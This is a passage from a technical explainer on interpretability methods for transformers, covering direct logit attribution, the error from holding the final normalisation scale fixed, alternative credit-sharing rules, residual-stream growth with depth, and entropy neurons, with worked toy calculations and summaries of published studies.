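The choice of reference prompts matters as much as the choice of rival. For the Colosseum prompt, subtracting a layer's average contribution over general text removes what is constant across prompts but keeps the layer's tendency to raise the logits of country names. Subtracting the average over prompts that ask for the country of other landmarks also removes most of that tendency, leaving what is specific to Italy.

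Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the prompt mentions two people, such as Alice and Bob, and then has Bob give a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Alice", the name that has appeared only once. In the control prompts, no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues counted how often each component appeared among those feeding the attention heads known to perform the task. On the control prompts, known members of the mechanism in layers 2–6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while components in layer 0 appeared almost as often as on the task prompts. These counts reflect influence between components rather than direct contributions to a logit, but they show the same problem with a zero baseline. A constant contribution may be essential to the answer, but it can't explain why the answer differs from one prompt to the next.

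### Averages over prompts

Averaging signed contributions can hide large contributions that cancel across prompts. If one layer adds 3 to the target logit on half the prompts and subtracts 3 on the rest, its mean is 0, below that of a layer that always adds 0.5. The mean absolute contribution reverses the order (3 against 0.5) but does not show whether a layer raises or lowers the logit. A safer report gives the signed mean, the spread, and the share of prompts on which the contribution is positive.

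Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads make substantial direct contributions on only a small share of tokens, so they based much of their analysis on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. This makes a head's role easier to see, but it leaves out the tokens where its contribution to the right answer is negative.

With logit differences, the average also depends on which token's logit is subtracted from the other's. For example, suppose half the prompts require "has" and half require "have". One layer always raises the logit of "has" by 2 relative to "have", and another raises the logit of the correct verb by 2 relative to the incorrect one. Averaging "has" minus "have" gives 2 for the first layer and 0 for the second, while averaging correct minus incorrect gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second.

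| Average contribution to | Always favours "has" | Favours the correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| "has" minus "have" | 2 | 0 |
| correct minus incorrect | 0 | 2 |

Each average hides one of the layers. If all the prompts had singular subjects, the two layers would look identical.

### Grammatical contrasts in MLP layers

Ferrando and colleagues applied logit differences to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical continuations. They used OPT-125M, two BLOOM models and three sizes of GPT-2, all with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The tests included nine sets from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs such as "Eva has scared these children/child", and separate sets on subject-verb agreement and the repeated-name task.

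ALTI-Logit, the main method of Ferrando and colleagues, traces the attention layers' contributions back to the input words. Suppose the stream at one position contributes 10 logits and half of its content comes from the word "upon", while the stream at another position contributes 4 logits and a quarter of its content comes from "upon". The word receives $10\cdot\frac12+4\cdot\frac14=6$ logits. Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the method ranked the grammatically decisive word first, with a score of 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. On sentences like "The grandfathers of Diana drink/drinks", ALTI-Logit averaged 0.95 in GPT-2 Small, against 0.62 for the best gradient or deletion method. But on sentences that test where "ever" may occur, it scored 0.42, below both a gradient method (0.79) and random order (0.60).

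Separately from these scores, Ferrando and colleagues split each MLP layer's contribution to the logit difference by neuron and found that a small subset of neurons consistently favoured the grammatical word. Neuron 383 (layer 11 in the figure, layer 10 in the text) favours "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Neuron 3038 in layer 11 favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". Neuron 2187 in layer 12 favours singular verbs in two different sets of agreement sentences. They did not ablate these neurons, so their results do not establish that the models depend on them.

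*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, the 18-block model from the addition example. The prompts came in pairs that differed in the number of the subject, and the target was the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's. MLP layers 13 to 16 made most of the direct contribution, and layer 13 contributed the most. Within layer 13, the largest contribution came from neuron 2069, which promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. If the target were instead "has" minus "have" for every prompt, this neuron's contributions would largely cancel when averaged over a set balanced between singular and plural subjects.

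In Spanish, layers 15, 16 and 17 had large direct contributions, and layer 17 contributed notably more than in English. Layer 13 still had the largest total effect of any MLP layer. In both languages, the neurons in these layers read the subject's number from the output of one attention head in layer 13, so the layers that add most to the logit difference do not compute the number themselves.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar attention head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but they copied activations between prompts instead of computing direct contributions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* studies agreement in models as large as Qwen2.5 32B, with 1,200 prompts, but it looks for shared directions in the residual stream and does not compare MLP layers. So it remains unclear whether a few late MLP layers also dominate the direct contributions in larger models.

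## The error made by holding the normalisation scale fixed

Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation scale at its value from the intact run so that the logit splits exactly into one term per write. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a transformer trained on Othello moves, fixes the scale for this reason. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use a word they were told to avoid, also treats the final normalisation as a fixed linear map when comparing attention and MLP layers.

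Removing a layer's output changes the residual stream, so the model would divide the stream by a different number. A contribution of 2 measured at the original scale therefore doesn't mean that the logit would be 2 lower without that layer.

### The exact direct effect of a write

Let $c$ be a write, $S=\sigma(r)$ the scale of the intact stream and $S'=\sigma(r-c)$ the scale after one subtracts the write. Let $z=w\cdot r/S$ be the logit without its bias terms, and $D=w\cdot c/S$ the direct contribution of $c$. (With LayerNorm, $r$ and $c$ stand for the centred vectors.) If later layers stay as they were, the logit after the removal is

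$$z'=\frac{w\cdot(r-c)}{S'}=\frac{S}{S'}\,(z-D).$$

With a fixed scale one would expect $z-D$. The actual value is $S/S'$ times that. The exact direct effect is therefore

$$E=z-z'=\frac{S}{S'}\,D+\Big(1-\frac{S}{S'}\Big)z .$$

This counts the logit with the write minus the logit without it, the reverse of the order used for ablations earlier, so that a helpful write scores positive on both measures. Subtracting $D$ gives the error of the fixed scale:

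$$E-D=\Big(1-\frac{S}{S'}\Big)(z-D).$$

The factor $z-D$ is what all the other writes contribute. So the error comes entirely from those contributions growing or shrinking when the scale changes, not from what the removed layer wrote along the target direction.

The toy stream from earlier, with $e=(0,3,0,0)$, $m_1=(4,0,0,0)$ and $m_2=(0,0,12,0)$, has a scale of 6.5 and a logit of 0.615. Removing each vector in turn gives:

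| Removed | Scale after | Logit after | Direct contribution | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 6.32 | 0.632 | 0 | −0.017 |
| $m_1$ | 6.18 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| $m_2$ | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.985 |

The second MLP layer contributes nothing directly to the logit but supplies most of the stream's length. Removing it lowers the scale from 6.5 to 2.5, so the 4 that $m_1$ wrote contributes 1.6 instead of 0.615. In the formula, $S/S'=2.6$, so the second layer's effect is $2.6\times 0+(1-2.6)\times 0.615=-0.985$. With the scale recomputed, the second layer lowers the logit by more than the first layer raises it.

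The exact direct effects in the table add up to −0.387, while the logit is 0.615. They describe three separate removals and do not divide the logit into shares. (Other methods keep an exact sum and still give layers credit for changing the scale.)

### When rescaling outweighs the direct contribution

The change in scale depends on the length of the write and its angle to the rest of the stream. If the two are perpendicular and the write supplies a fraction $f$ of the stream's squared length, then $S/S'=1/\sqrt{1-f}$, which is 1.026 for $f=5\%$. Suppose the logit is 15 and the write's direct contribution is 0.1. Removing the write raises the other writes' contribution of 14.9 by 2.6%, or 0.39, so the exact direct effect is about −0.29. Holding the scale fixed therefore makes the layer appear to raise the logit slightly when its direct effect is to lower it. If the direct contribution were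 3, the exact direct effect would be 2.69, and the error would hardly matter.

Rescaling therefore dominates when the logit is large, the direct contribution is small and the write is long. If a write cancels enough of the existing stream, removing the write instead makes the stream longer, which shrinks the other contributions.

The error also depends on the choice of target, because $z$ is the score under study. A logit difference of 3.1, like the one between "has" and "have" in the earlier example, is small, so rescaling changes it little. Raw logits in GPT-2 can be around −100. To the extent that this offset comes from the writes and not from biases, the same 5% write would produce an error of about +2.6. When the target is a raw logit, an offset shared by all the tokens contributes to the exact direct effect of every layer that changes the scale.

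For very short writes the formula simplifies to

$$E\approx\frac{1}{S}\Big(w-\frac{w\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r\Big)\cdot c .$$

The bracket is the target direction minus its component along the stream. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video classifier outputs, uses this corrected direction because the uncorrected one gives credit to inputs that only rescale the stream. In its experiments, the component along the stream was 32–44% of the readout direction.

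The plainest case is a write that is a scaled copy of the final stream. If $c=0.2\,r$, its direct contribution is a fifth of the logit. Removing it makes the stream 20% shorter, the normalisation undoes the change, and the logit stays where it was. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove a general version of this: behind a final normalisation, a slightly longer or shorter final vector does not change the model's loss. (The proof ignores the tiny constant under the square root.)

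### How large the error is in GPT-2 Small

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and took the logit of the correct next token as the target. For each head they computed the direct contribution. They also subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation and recorded the exact direct effect. Their measure of error is the average gap between the two as a share of the average size of the exact effect:

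$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,|D-E|}{\operatorname{mean}\,|E|}\times 100\% .$$

The error was 49.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. In a copy of the model with some extra training but the same normalisation, it was 57.85% (38.52% to 74.52%). The intervals overlap heavily, so the extra training may have made no difference. In a third copy, from which Baroni and colleagues had removed the normalisation, the error was 0%. It had to be, because a constant scale makes $S/S'$ equal to 1 and reduces the formula to $E=D$. This result confirms that the code works and that all of the error in the other two models comes from the normalisation.

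The error of about half is an average, so individual heads may be off by more or less. Baroni and colleagues divided one average by another because they found no consistent ratio between the two measures across samples, so no single correction factor would fix the direct contributions. The average also doesn't show whether the heads' ranking would change.

The main limitation is that the 49% error is for attention heads, so it can't be used as the error for MLP layers. A whole MLP layer may write a longer vector than a single head and so change the scale more, but its direct contribution may also be larger, and the percentage depends on both.

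There is some evidence on MLP layers, but it is mixed. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* checks three neurons and concludes that worries about leaving out the normalisation are "not dire". However, those neurons have large direct contributions, and the formula predicts little harm in such cases.

The opposite case occurs in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. A few of its neurons, known as confidence neurons, write long vectors that move all the logits by nearly the same amount, so their direct contribution to any logit difference is close to zero. But they also lengthen the residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks the differences between logits and lowers the model's confidence. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the model's loss rose. No layer comes after this one, so later layers can't have caused the rise. In the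 copy of the model without normalisation, the same replacement had no effect on the loss.

Part of that contrast may come from the extra training, since the neurons also mattered less in the copy that kept its normalisation. A blog post also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating them had far less impact in the largest GPT-2 models than in the smaller ones.

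The rescaling can also matter inside a network. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four entries of the stream with unusually large values to zero wherever the full-attention layers of a 340-million-parameter model read it. The model had averaged 28.91% on four tasks. The deletion cut this to 4.49% with ordinary normalisation, and to 15.23% with the scale held at its value from before the deletion. About 11 of the 24 points lost therefore came from the immediate rescaling of the remaining entries. These normalisations were at the inputs to attention, so these results don't measure the size of the error in a logit.

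### GPT-2 models without normalisation

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made the first version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation. The method replaces each scale, which the model normally recomputes for every token, with its average over a sample of text. Each normalisation is then a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Replacing all the scales at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim replaced them in stages and trained the model further between stages. The first token of a text temporarily needed its own fixed scale, because the residual stream vector there has a much larger norm than elsewhere.

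Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small they first removed the normalisations in front of the MLP layers, one every two training steps. They then removed those in front of attention, which they split into two parts, and removed the final normalisation at step 104 of 300. An extra training penalty pulled the scales at different positions towards a common value, so that one constant could suit them all.

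Kanavalau and colleagues later removed all the normalisations gradually and together, using a penalty to keep the size of the final stream near a fixed target. The table gives the loss on held-out web text (the average negative log-probability of the correct token, where lower is better). The models in the first column received extra training but kept their normalisation.

| GPT-2 model | Normalisation kept | Removed by Baroni and colleagues | Removed by Kanavalau and colleagues |
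|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Baroni and colleagues' models perform slightly worse than the originals, and longer training did not close the gap in their experiments. The models are also overconfident. On The Pile, a broad collection of texts, their XL model had an average loss of 130 because of three sequences with token combinations absent from its extra training. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

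Only the final normalisation matters for direct contributions, since the others act before the writes reach the final stream. Kanavalau and colleagues prefer to remove all the others and keep the final one, because training is more stable that way. Their explanation is that, once the correct token has the highest logit, a model without a final normalisation can lower its loss just by making all its logits larger. The version they prefer therefore still has the error from the fixed scale.

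Other models without normalisation exist. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a variant the size of GPT-2 Small. This raised the loss by 0.0087, though the comparison is with the model before its extra training. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers without normalisation. In those models the direct contributions are exact, and the MLP layers supplied 88–99% of the correct logit in modular addition. With normalisation, the qualitative patterns persisted, but the quantitative differences were smaller.

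Heimersheim takes the small drop in performance after removing normalisation as evidence that fixing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". This supports the convention only partly, because it shows that a model can learn to do without normalisation, while the original model may still rely on it, as the confidence neurons suggest. Heimersheim also notes that GPT-2 does not work at all if its normalisations are made linear without extra training.

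But that failure is not evidence against direct logit attribution, because the removal procedure replaces each run's scale with an average over many texts.

Baroni and colleagues first wrote that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that it is not essential for comparable performance in these models. This claim is safer, but the models without normalisation still differ from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalisation and stays between roughly 300 and 500 without it. An attribution that is exact for the altered model may therefore be wrong for the original.

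### Why attribution patching did not improve

Researchers had also blamed normalisation for errors in attribution patching, a cheap way to estimate what happens when one copies an internal state from one prompt into another. Doing the copying itself (activation patching) requires a new run for each place in the network. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two states by the gradient of the output, which covers every place with two forward runs and one backward run:

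$$\Delta\approx\nabla_{a} f\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

Normalisation makes the gradient zero along the direction of the residual stream, so the estimated effect of even a large change in that direction is zero. Removing normalisation should therefore improve the estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the repeated-name task, copying the residual stream in front of each block. They summed the absolute errors over positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the control's total. The difference averaged −0.026 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing normalisation did not improve the estimates.

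The likely reason is that a change made before a block passes through all the attention and MLP layers that follow, which are non-linear even without normalisation. A direct contribution skips those layers, and the final normalisation is the only non-linear step between it and the logit, so removing that step removes the whole error.

### What the fixed scale gets right

Within one prompt, the fixed scale preserves the order of the direct contributions, so *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* omits it. Neutralising its 50 top-ranked heads in the open model Qwen3-8B lowered the score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to 0, while neutralising random heads made little difference. However, later layers can respond in this test, so it does not isolate the error from the normalisation.

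The derivative of the final normalisation rescales each write and removes its component along the stream. The study also describes this derivative as close to a plain rescaling, but the removal affects some writes more than others.

The defence therefore does not extend to the order of the exact direct effects. Suppose the logit is 10. Layer A contributes 1 and supplies 1% of the stream's squared length, and layer B contributes 1.5 and supplies 20%, with each layer's output perpendicular to the rest of the stream. B has the larger direct contribution, but the exact direct effects are 0.95 for A and 0.50 for B. The order reverses because removing B enlarges everything else by 12%, whereas dividing both contributions by a shared number would preserve their order.

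Exact direct effects, unlike direct contributions, are not additive, so the effect of removing a group of layers cannot be found by summing their separate effects. In the toy stream, removing $e$ and $m_2$ together has an effect of −1.385, while their separate effects sum to −1.002.

In a model without output biases, the change of scale affects how confident the model is but not the order of the tokens. After a removal the target score is $(S/S')(z-D)$, and $S/S'$ is always positive, so removing a write reverses the preference between two tokens exactly when its direct contribution exceeds the whole logit difference. If "has" leads "have" by 3.1, removing a write with a direct contribution of 3.5 reverses the preference on the direct route, and removing one with a contribution of 2.5 does not, however long either write is.

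Researchers disagree about which measure should be the default. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues for a fixed scale even when computing gradients, because the normalisation amplifies the rest when a component is removed. This is a form of self-repair, and it makes the component look less important than it was. *READ*, by contrast, argues that a write that only rescales the stream deserves no credit.

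Holding the scale fixed measures what a layer put into the sum. Any claim about removing that write requires recomputing the scale, which measures how the logit would change if the write were missing from the final stream. This doesn't require another run of the model, because one can subtract each stored write in turn from the final stream and normalise again. A large gap between the fixed-scale and recomputed values identifies a layer that affects the logit partly by changing the size of the stream.

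## Sharing credit when a layer changes the size of the stream

Recomputing the normalisation scale reveals layers that change a logit without writing anything along the target direction, but the resulting effects do not add up to the logit. Other rules also credit layers for changing the scale, and under some of them the credits add up exactly to the logit. These rules can give very different results because they measure different things.

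All of them use the same function. For any vector $x$ of the same size as the residual stream, let

$$g(x)=\frac{w\cdot x}{\sigma(x)}$$

be the logit that $x$ would produce if the model normalised it and read it along the target direction, leaving out the biases. (With LayerNorm, $x$ and the writes again stand for the centred vectors.) For the final stream, $g(r)$ is the model's own logit without its biases.

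### Reading the stream after each layer

The logit lens supplies the simplest rule. One applies $g$ to the running total before and after each layer and credits the layer with the change. To separate an MLP layer from the attention layer in the same block, the first reading has to come between the two:

$$\Delta_\ell = g(x_\ell)-g(x_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}}).$$

In the toy stream, the embedding $(0,3,0,0)$ gives a reading of 0. The first MLP layer writes 4 along the target direction, which brings the scale to 2.5 and the reading to 1.6. The second layer writes 12 in an entry where the target direction is zero, which raises the scale to 6.5 and lowers the reading to 0.615. The first layer's increment is therefore +1.6 and the second's is −0.985. The embedding's reading plus the increments always equals the final logit, because each intermediate reading is added once and subtracted once.

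The second layer's −0.985 is also its exact direct effect. This is true of the last write in any model, because removing it restores the stream to its state just before that write. For earlier layers, the two measures differ. The first layer raised the reading by 1.6 when it wrote, but removing its write from the finished stream lowers the reading by only 0.615.

*IG-Lens* applies the same rule to probabilities. In its example from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, layer 14 lowers the probability of "capital" by 0.081 and layer 15 raises it by 0.080, which the final probability alone would not show. *IG-Lens* acknowledges that an exact sum requires ignoring the effects a layer has through later layers. It also proposes an ablation test of whether the layers with large increments are the ones the prediction depends on, but reports no results.

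### Why gradient credits add up to zero

Another option is to take the dot product of each write with the gradient of $g$ at the final stream, $\nabla g(r)$. This gradient is the target direction without its component along the stream, divided by the scale. It is the same corrected direction that approximates the exact direct effect of very short writes. For the toy stream, this method gives −0.033 for the embedding, +0.557 for the first MLP layer and −0.524 for the second. These shares add up to zero, although the logit is 0.615.

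They always add up to zero. Multiplying the stream by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies both $w\cdot r$ and $\sigma(r)$ by $\lambda$, so $g(\lambda r)=g(r)$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda=1$ gives

$$\nabla g(r)\cdot r=0 .$$

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the stream. Since $r$ is the sum of the embedding and all the writes,

$$\nabla g(r)\cdot e+\sum_\ell \nabla g(r)\cdot a_\ell+\sum_\ell \nabla g(r)\cdot m_\ell=0 .$$

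The credits still correctly describe the effects of small changes. Making the first MLP layer's write 1% longer would raise the logit by about 0.0056, and making the second layer's write 1% longer would lower it by about 0.0052. But if every vector in the sum grew by 1%, the logit would not change, so the credits can't serve as shares of the logit.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, ran into this problem with a popular method that multiplies each input by its gradient. With $\epsilon$ as the tiny constant under LayerNorm's square root, Ali and colleagues proved that only a fraction

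$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

of the total credit survives the passage through the normalisation. With the toy stream's squared scale of 42.25 as the variance and $\epsilon=0.00001$, that is about one part in four million. They call this a relevance collapse.

Their remedy is to treat the scale as a constant when computing the gradient. At the final normalisation, this gives exactly the same direct contributions as direct logit attribution. Combined with a similar rule for attention, it outperformed existing methods on most of their tests, which ranked parts of the input rather than layers. Fixing the scale improves on the plain gradient if the shares need to add up, but it gives the second toy layer no credit.

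### Averaging over the order of the layers

The logit lens gives the first toy layer 1.6 partly because that layer comes first. If we add the stored writes in the opposite order, the second layer's 12 leaves the reading at 0, because there is no score yet for the larger scale to shrink. The second layer therefore gets no credit, and the first layer's 4 then raises the reading to 0.615.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. For $n$ writes $c_1,\dots,c_n$, with the embedding always present, the credit of $c_i$ is

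$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[g(e+P_i+c_i)-g(e+P_i)\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the sum of the writes that precede $c_i$ in the given order. The toy stream has two orders, so the first layer gets $(1.6+0.615)/2\approx 1.108$ and the second gets $(-0.985+0)/2\approx -0.492$. (The embedding has to stay in because an empty stream has a scale of zero, which leaves $g$ undefined.)

| Rule | $e$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Sum | Question it answers |
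|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | 0 | 0.615 | 0 | 0.615 | What did each vector put into the final sum? |
| Exact direct effect | −0.017 | 0.615 | −0.985 | −0.387 | How much would the logit change without this vector in the final stream? |
| Logit-lens increments | 0 | 1.6 | −0.985 | 0.615 | How did the reading change when the layer wrote? |
| Gradient times write | −0.033 | 0.557 | −0.524 | 0 | How does the logit respond to a slightly longer write? |
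| Shapley value | 0 | 1.108 | −0.492 | 0.615 | How much does the write change the reading on average, over all orders? |

The zeros for $e$ under the lens and the Shapley value are the starting reading, $g(e)$. In another model this need not be zero.

The rules disagree even about which MLP layer has the larger effect. The first layer's effect is larger in magnitude under every rule except the exact direct effect, under which the second layer's is larger.

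None of these rules is the correct one in general. Logit-lens increments follow the order in which the model computes, so they suit describing how a prediction develops. But the model never applies its final normalisation to the intermediate streams, so the early readings are partly hypothetical. The Shapley value treats all layers alike, but most of the orders it averages over could not occur in the model. For example, the second layer computes its write from a stream that contains the first layer's write, but the Shapley value also adds the second layer's write to streams without the first's. Computing it exactly also takes too much compute for deep models. The largest GPT-2 has 96 writes besides the embedding, which makes $2^{96}$ subsets, so one would have to sample orders at random.

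A small Shapley calculation can separate the two ways in which a write changes a reading. Let $a=w\cdot x$ be the projection before the write and $b=1/\sigma(x)$ the factor that the normalisation applies to it, with $a'$ and $b'$ their values afterwards. The reading is $ab$, and

$$a'b'-ab=\frac{b+b'}{2}\,(a'-a)+\frac{a+a'}{2}\,(b'-b).$$

For the first toy layer, the projection accounts for +2.133 and the scale for −0.533, for a total of 1.6. For the second, the projection accounts for 0 and the scale for the whole −0.985. *MambaLIFT* (2026), an attribution method for the image model VMamba, uses this kind of two-part Shapley split between a value and LayerNorm's shared scale. It stresses that the equivalence holds only for this product, not for the whole network, and that a complete sum does not show that an attribution is causally valid.

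### The path-averaged gradient

The gradient at the final stream fails as a way to divide the logit because it describes only tiny changes. *READ* (October 2026) averages the gradient along the path that the stream takes while a block writes to it. If $r^{(\ell-1)}$ is the stream before block $\ell$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ is everything the block writes, the averaged direction is

$$\bar g^{(\ell)}=\int_0^1 \nabla g\big(r^{(\ell-1)}+s\,m^{(\ell)}\big)\,ds .$$

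The block's credit is the dot product of this direction with its write. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,g\big(r^{(\ell-1)}+s\,m^{(\ell)}\big)=\nabla g\big(r^{(\ell-1)}+s\,m^{(\ell)}\big)\cdot m^{(\ell)},$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\bar g^{(\ell)}\cdot m^{(\ell)}=g\big(r^{(\ell)}\big)-g\big(r^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

The credit of a whole block is therefore its logit-lens increment, which can be computed without the integral. The averaged direction is useful for dividing that increment among parts of the block's write. Because it is a single vector for the whole write, one can project any part onto it, and the resulting credits add up exactly to the increment.

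In the toy stream, the averaged direction for the first MLP layer is $(0.4,-0.2,0,0)$. Suppose two neurons produce that layer's write, one contributing $(4,2,0,0)$ and the other $(0,-2,0,0)$. The first neuron gets $1.6-0.4=1.2$. The second gets 0.4 because it keeps the stream shorter. With a fixed scale, it would get zero, since it writes nothing along the target direction.

*READ* divides credit among the parts of a video instead of among neurons. It works on VideoMamba, a video classifier whose state-space blocks pass information along the sequence through a running state rather than through attention. The gradient removes a component that makes up 32–44% of the readout direction in this model. The length of that component is proportional to the size of the logit, so the correction matters most for high logits.

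The blocks' outputs were also too large for a single gradient to be accurate. The median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. The cosine between the path-averaged direction and the gradient at the final stream was 0.9997 for the last block but 0.938 for the first. In this model, then, a gradient taken at the end is least reliable for the earliest blocks.

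*READ* tested whether the better direction gives better explanations by comparing three directions on 2,000 clips each from the Something-Something V2 and Kinetics-400 datasets. The test ranked whole frames, regions within frames, and both together. A ranking scores high when restoring the top-ranked parts of a clip quickly brings the prediction back and deleting them quickly destroys it.

| Readout direction | Something-Something: frames | regions | both | Kinetics: frames | regions | both |
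|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.156 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.130 | 0.396 | 0.414 |
| Gradient at the final stream | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.144 | 0.420 | 0.439 |
| Path-averaged gradient | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

The path-averaged gradient beat the classifier weights in five of the six comparisons. It beat the final gradient in five and tied with it in the sixth. The gains were modest. A competing method, MambaLRP, ranked regions more faithfully than *READ* on all three datasets in the main comparison, so the quality of an explanation depends on more than the readout direction.

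The algebra applies to transformers, because it requires only a sum of writes followed by a normalisation. The measurements may not carry over, because the sizes of the writes, the angle between the target direction and the stream, and the gains in the table all come from video classifiers, and the test ranked pieces of input rather than MLP layers.

### How the stream grows with depth

The choice of rule matters more when the stream's size changes a lot between the first layer and the last. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured this change in several families of language models. In the largest GPT-2, the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per block between layers 5 and 41, or about 4.9-fold over those 36 blocks.

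Two of the rules give different results when the stream grows this way. Suppose the logit lens gives 10 at layer 5 and no later layer writes anything along the target direction. Each block still lengthens the stream by 4.5%, so the logit-lens value falls by 4.3% per block and reaches about 2 at layer 41. Logit-lens increments would assign the later layers a total of −8 logits, even though none of them wrote anything against the target. With the scale fixed at its final value, the later layers get zero and the early ones get about 2 in total.

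The fixed scale favours late layers in a different way. Heimersheim and Turner found that MLP outputs grow at roughly the same rate as the stream. If a write at layer 41 is about five times as long as one at layer 5 and equally well aligned with the target direction, its direct contribution is also about five times as large. The late layer did add more to the sum, but the early write made up a similar share of the stream when it entered. The ratio therefore does not show that the late layer changed the prediction five times as much at the time.

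Heimersheim and Turner's favoured guess is that growth of the stream is a convenient way to displace old information. Each layer reads a normalised stream, so its input doesn't directly show how long a vector it would have to write to cancel an earlier one. Writing new vectors slightly longer than the old ones would be easier.

Some of what the layers write must point along the existing stream, because the stream would grow far more slowly than it does if the writes were independent of it. This part adds to a layer's direct contribution whenever the stream already points towards the target, but it doesn't change the stream's direction and so doesn't change the reading.

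The pattern is common but not universal. The stream grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small, shrank in parts of some EleutherAI models, and followed a different curve at the first token of a text. Measuring the scale at each layer of the model being studied is therefore safer than assuming a growth rate.

#### The "curse of depth"

Later work connects this growth to the weak influence of late layers in pre-norm transformers. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, describe how the same write turns a longer stream less. For example, a perpendicular write of length 5 turns a stream of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 50 by only about 6. The layer reads a normalised input, so it may write much the same vector in both cases. Late layers could compensate with larger outputs, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) argues that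 the growing stream creates pressure for them to do so. But larger outputs require larger weights, which training usually penalises.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, showed that if the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The exponential growth mentioned in their abstract is only the upper bound. They also removed layers one at a time from open models. In the pre-norm models, from the Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek families, removing any one of many later layers barely changed the score on a general knowledge test. In BERT-Large, which normalises the stream after every addition, the later layers mattered most.

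Comparing different open models can't isolate the effect of depth, so Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of the same design with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. The variance of the final stream rose with depth. To test each layer, they replaced it with its best linear approximation and counted it as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. They report that the useful share fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, but their table of layer counts implies a fall from 1.00 to 0.56. The 32-layer model still had more useful layers in total and performed best.

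It is less certain whether growth causes the weakness. Sun and colleagues proposed dividing layer $\ell$'s normalisation output by $\sqrt{\ell}$, which slowed the growth and improved their models. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same change and found that it did not improve the use of late layers on three diagnostics. If growth were the whole explanation, slowing it should have improved those results too.

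### Neurons that work through the scale

The second MLP layer of the toy stream, with its long write and zero projection, is an extreme case, but trained models contain neurons much like it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied what they call entropy neurons, the confidence neurons of the earlier experiments without normalisation. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.)

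Stolfo and colleagues used the unembedding to explain why these last-layer neurons make only small direct contributions. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding splits GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream into 768 perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly each one directly affects the logits. From about the 755th onwards, the effect is close to zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these last directions, so they affect the logits mainly by lengthening the stream.

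A controlled ablation confirmed that the scale mediates the effect. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with it held fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of the six, the change with the scale fixed was a small fraction of the change with it recomputed. Direct logit attribution would have missed most of these neurons' effect.

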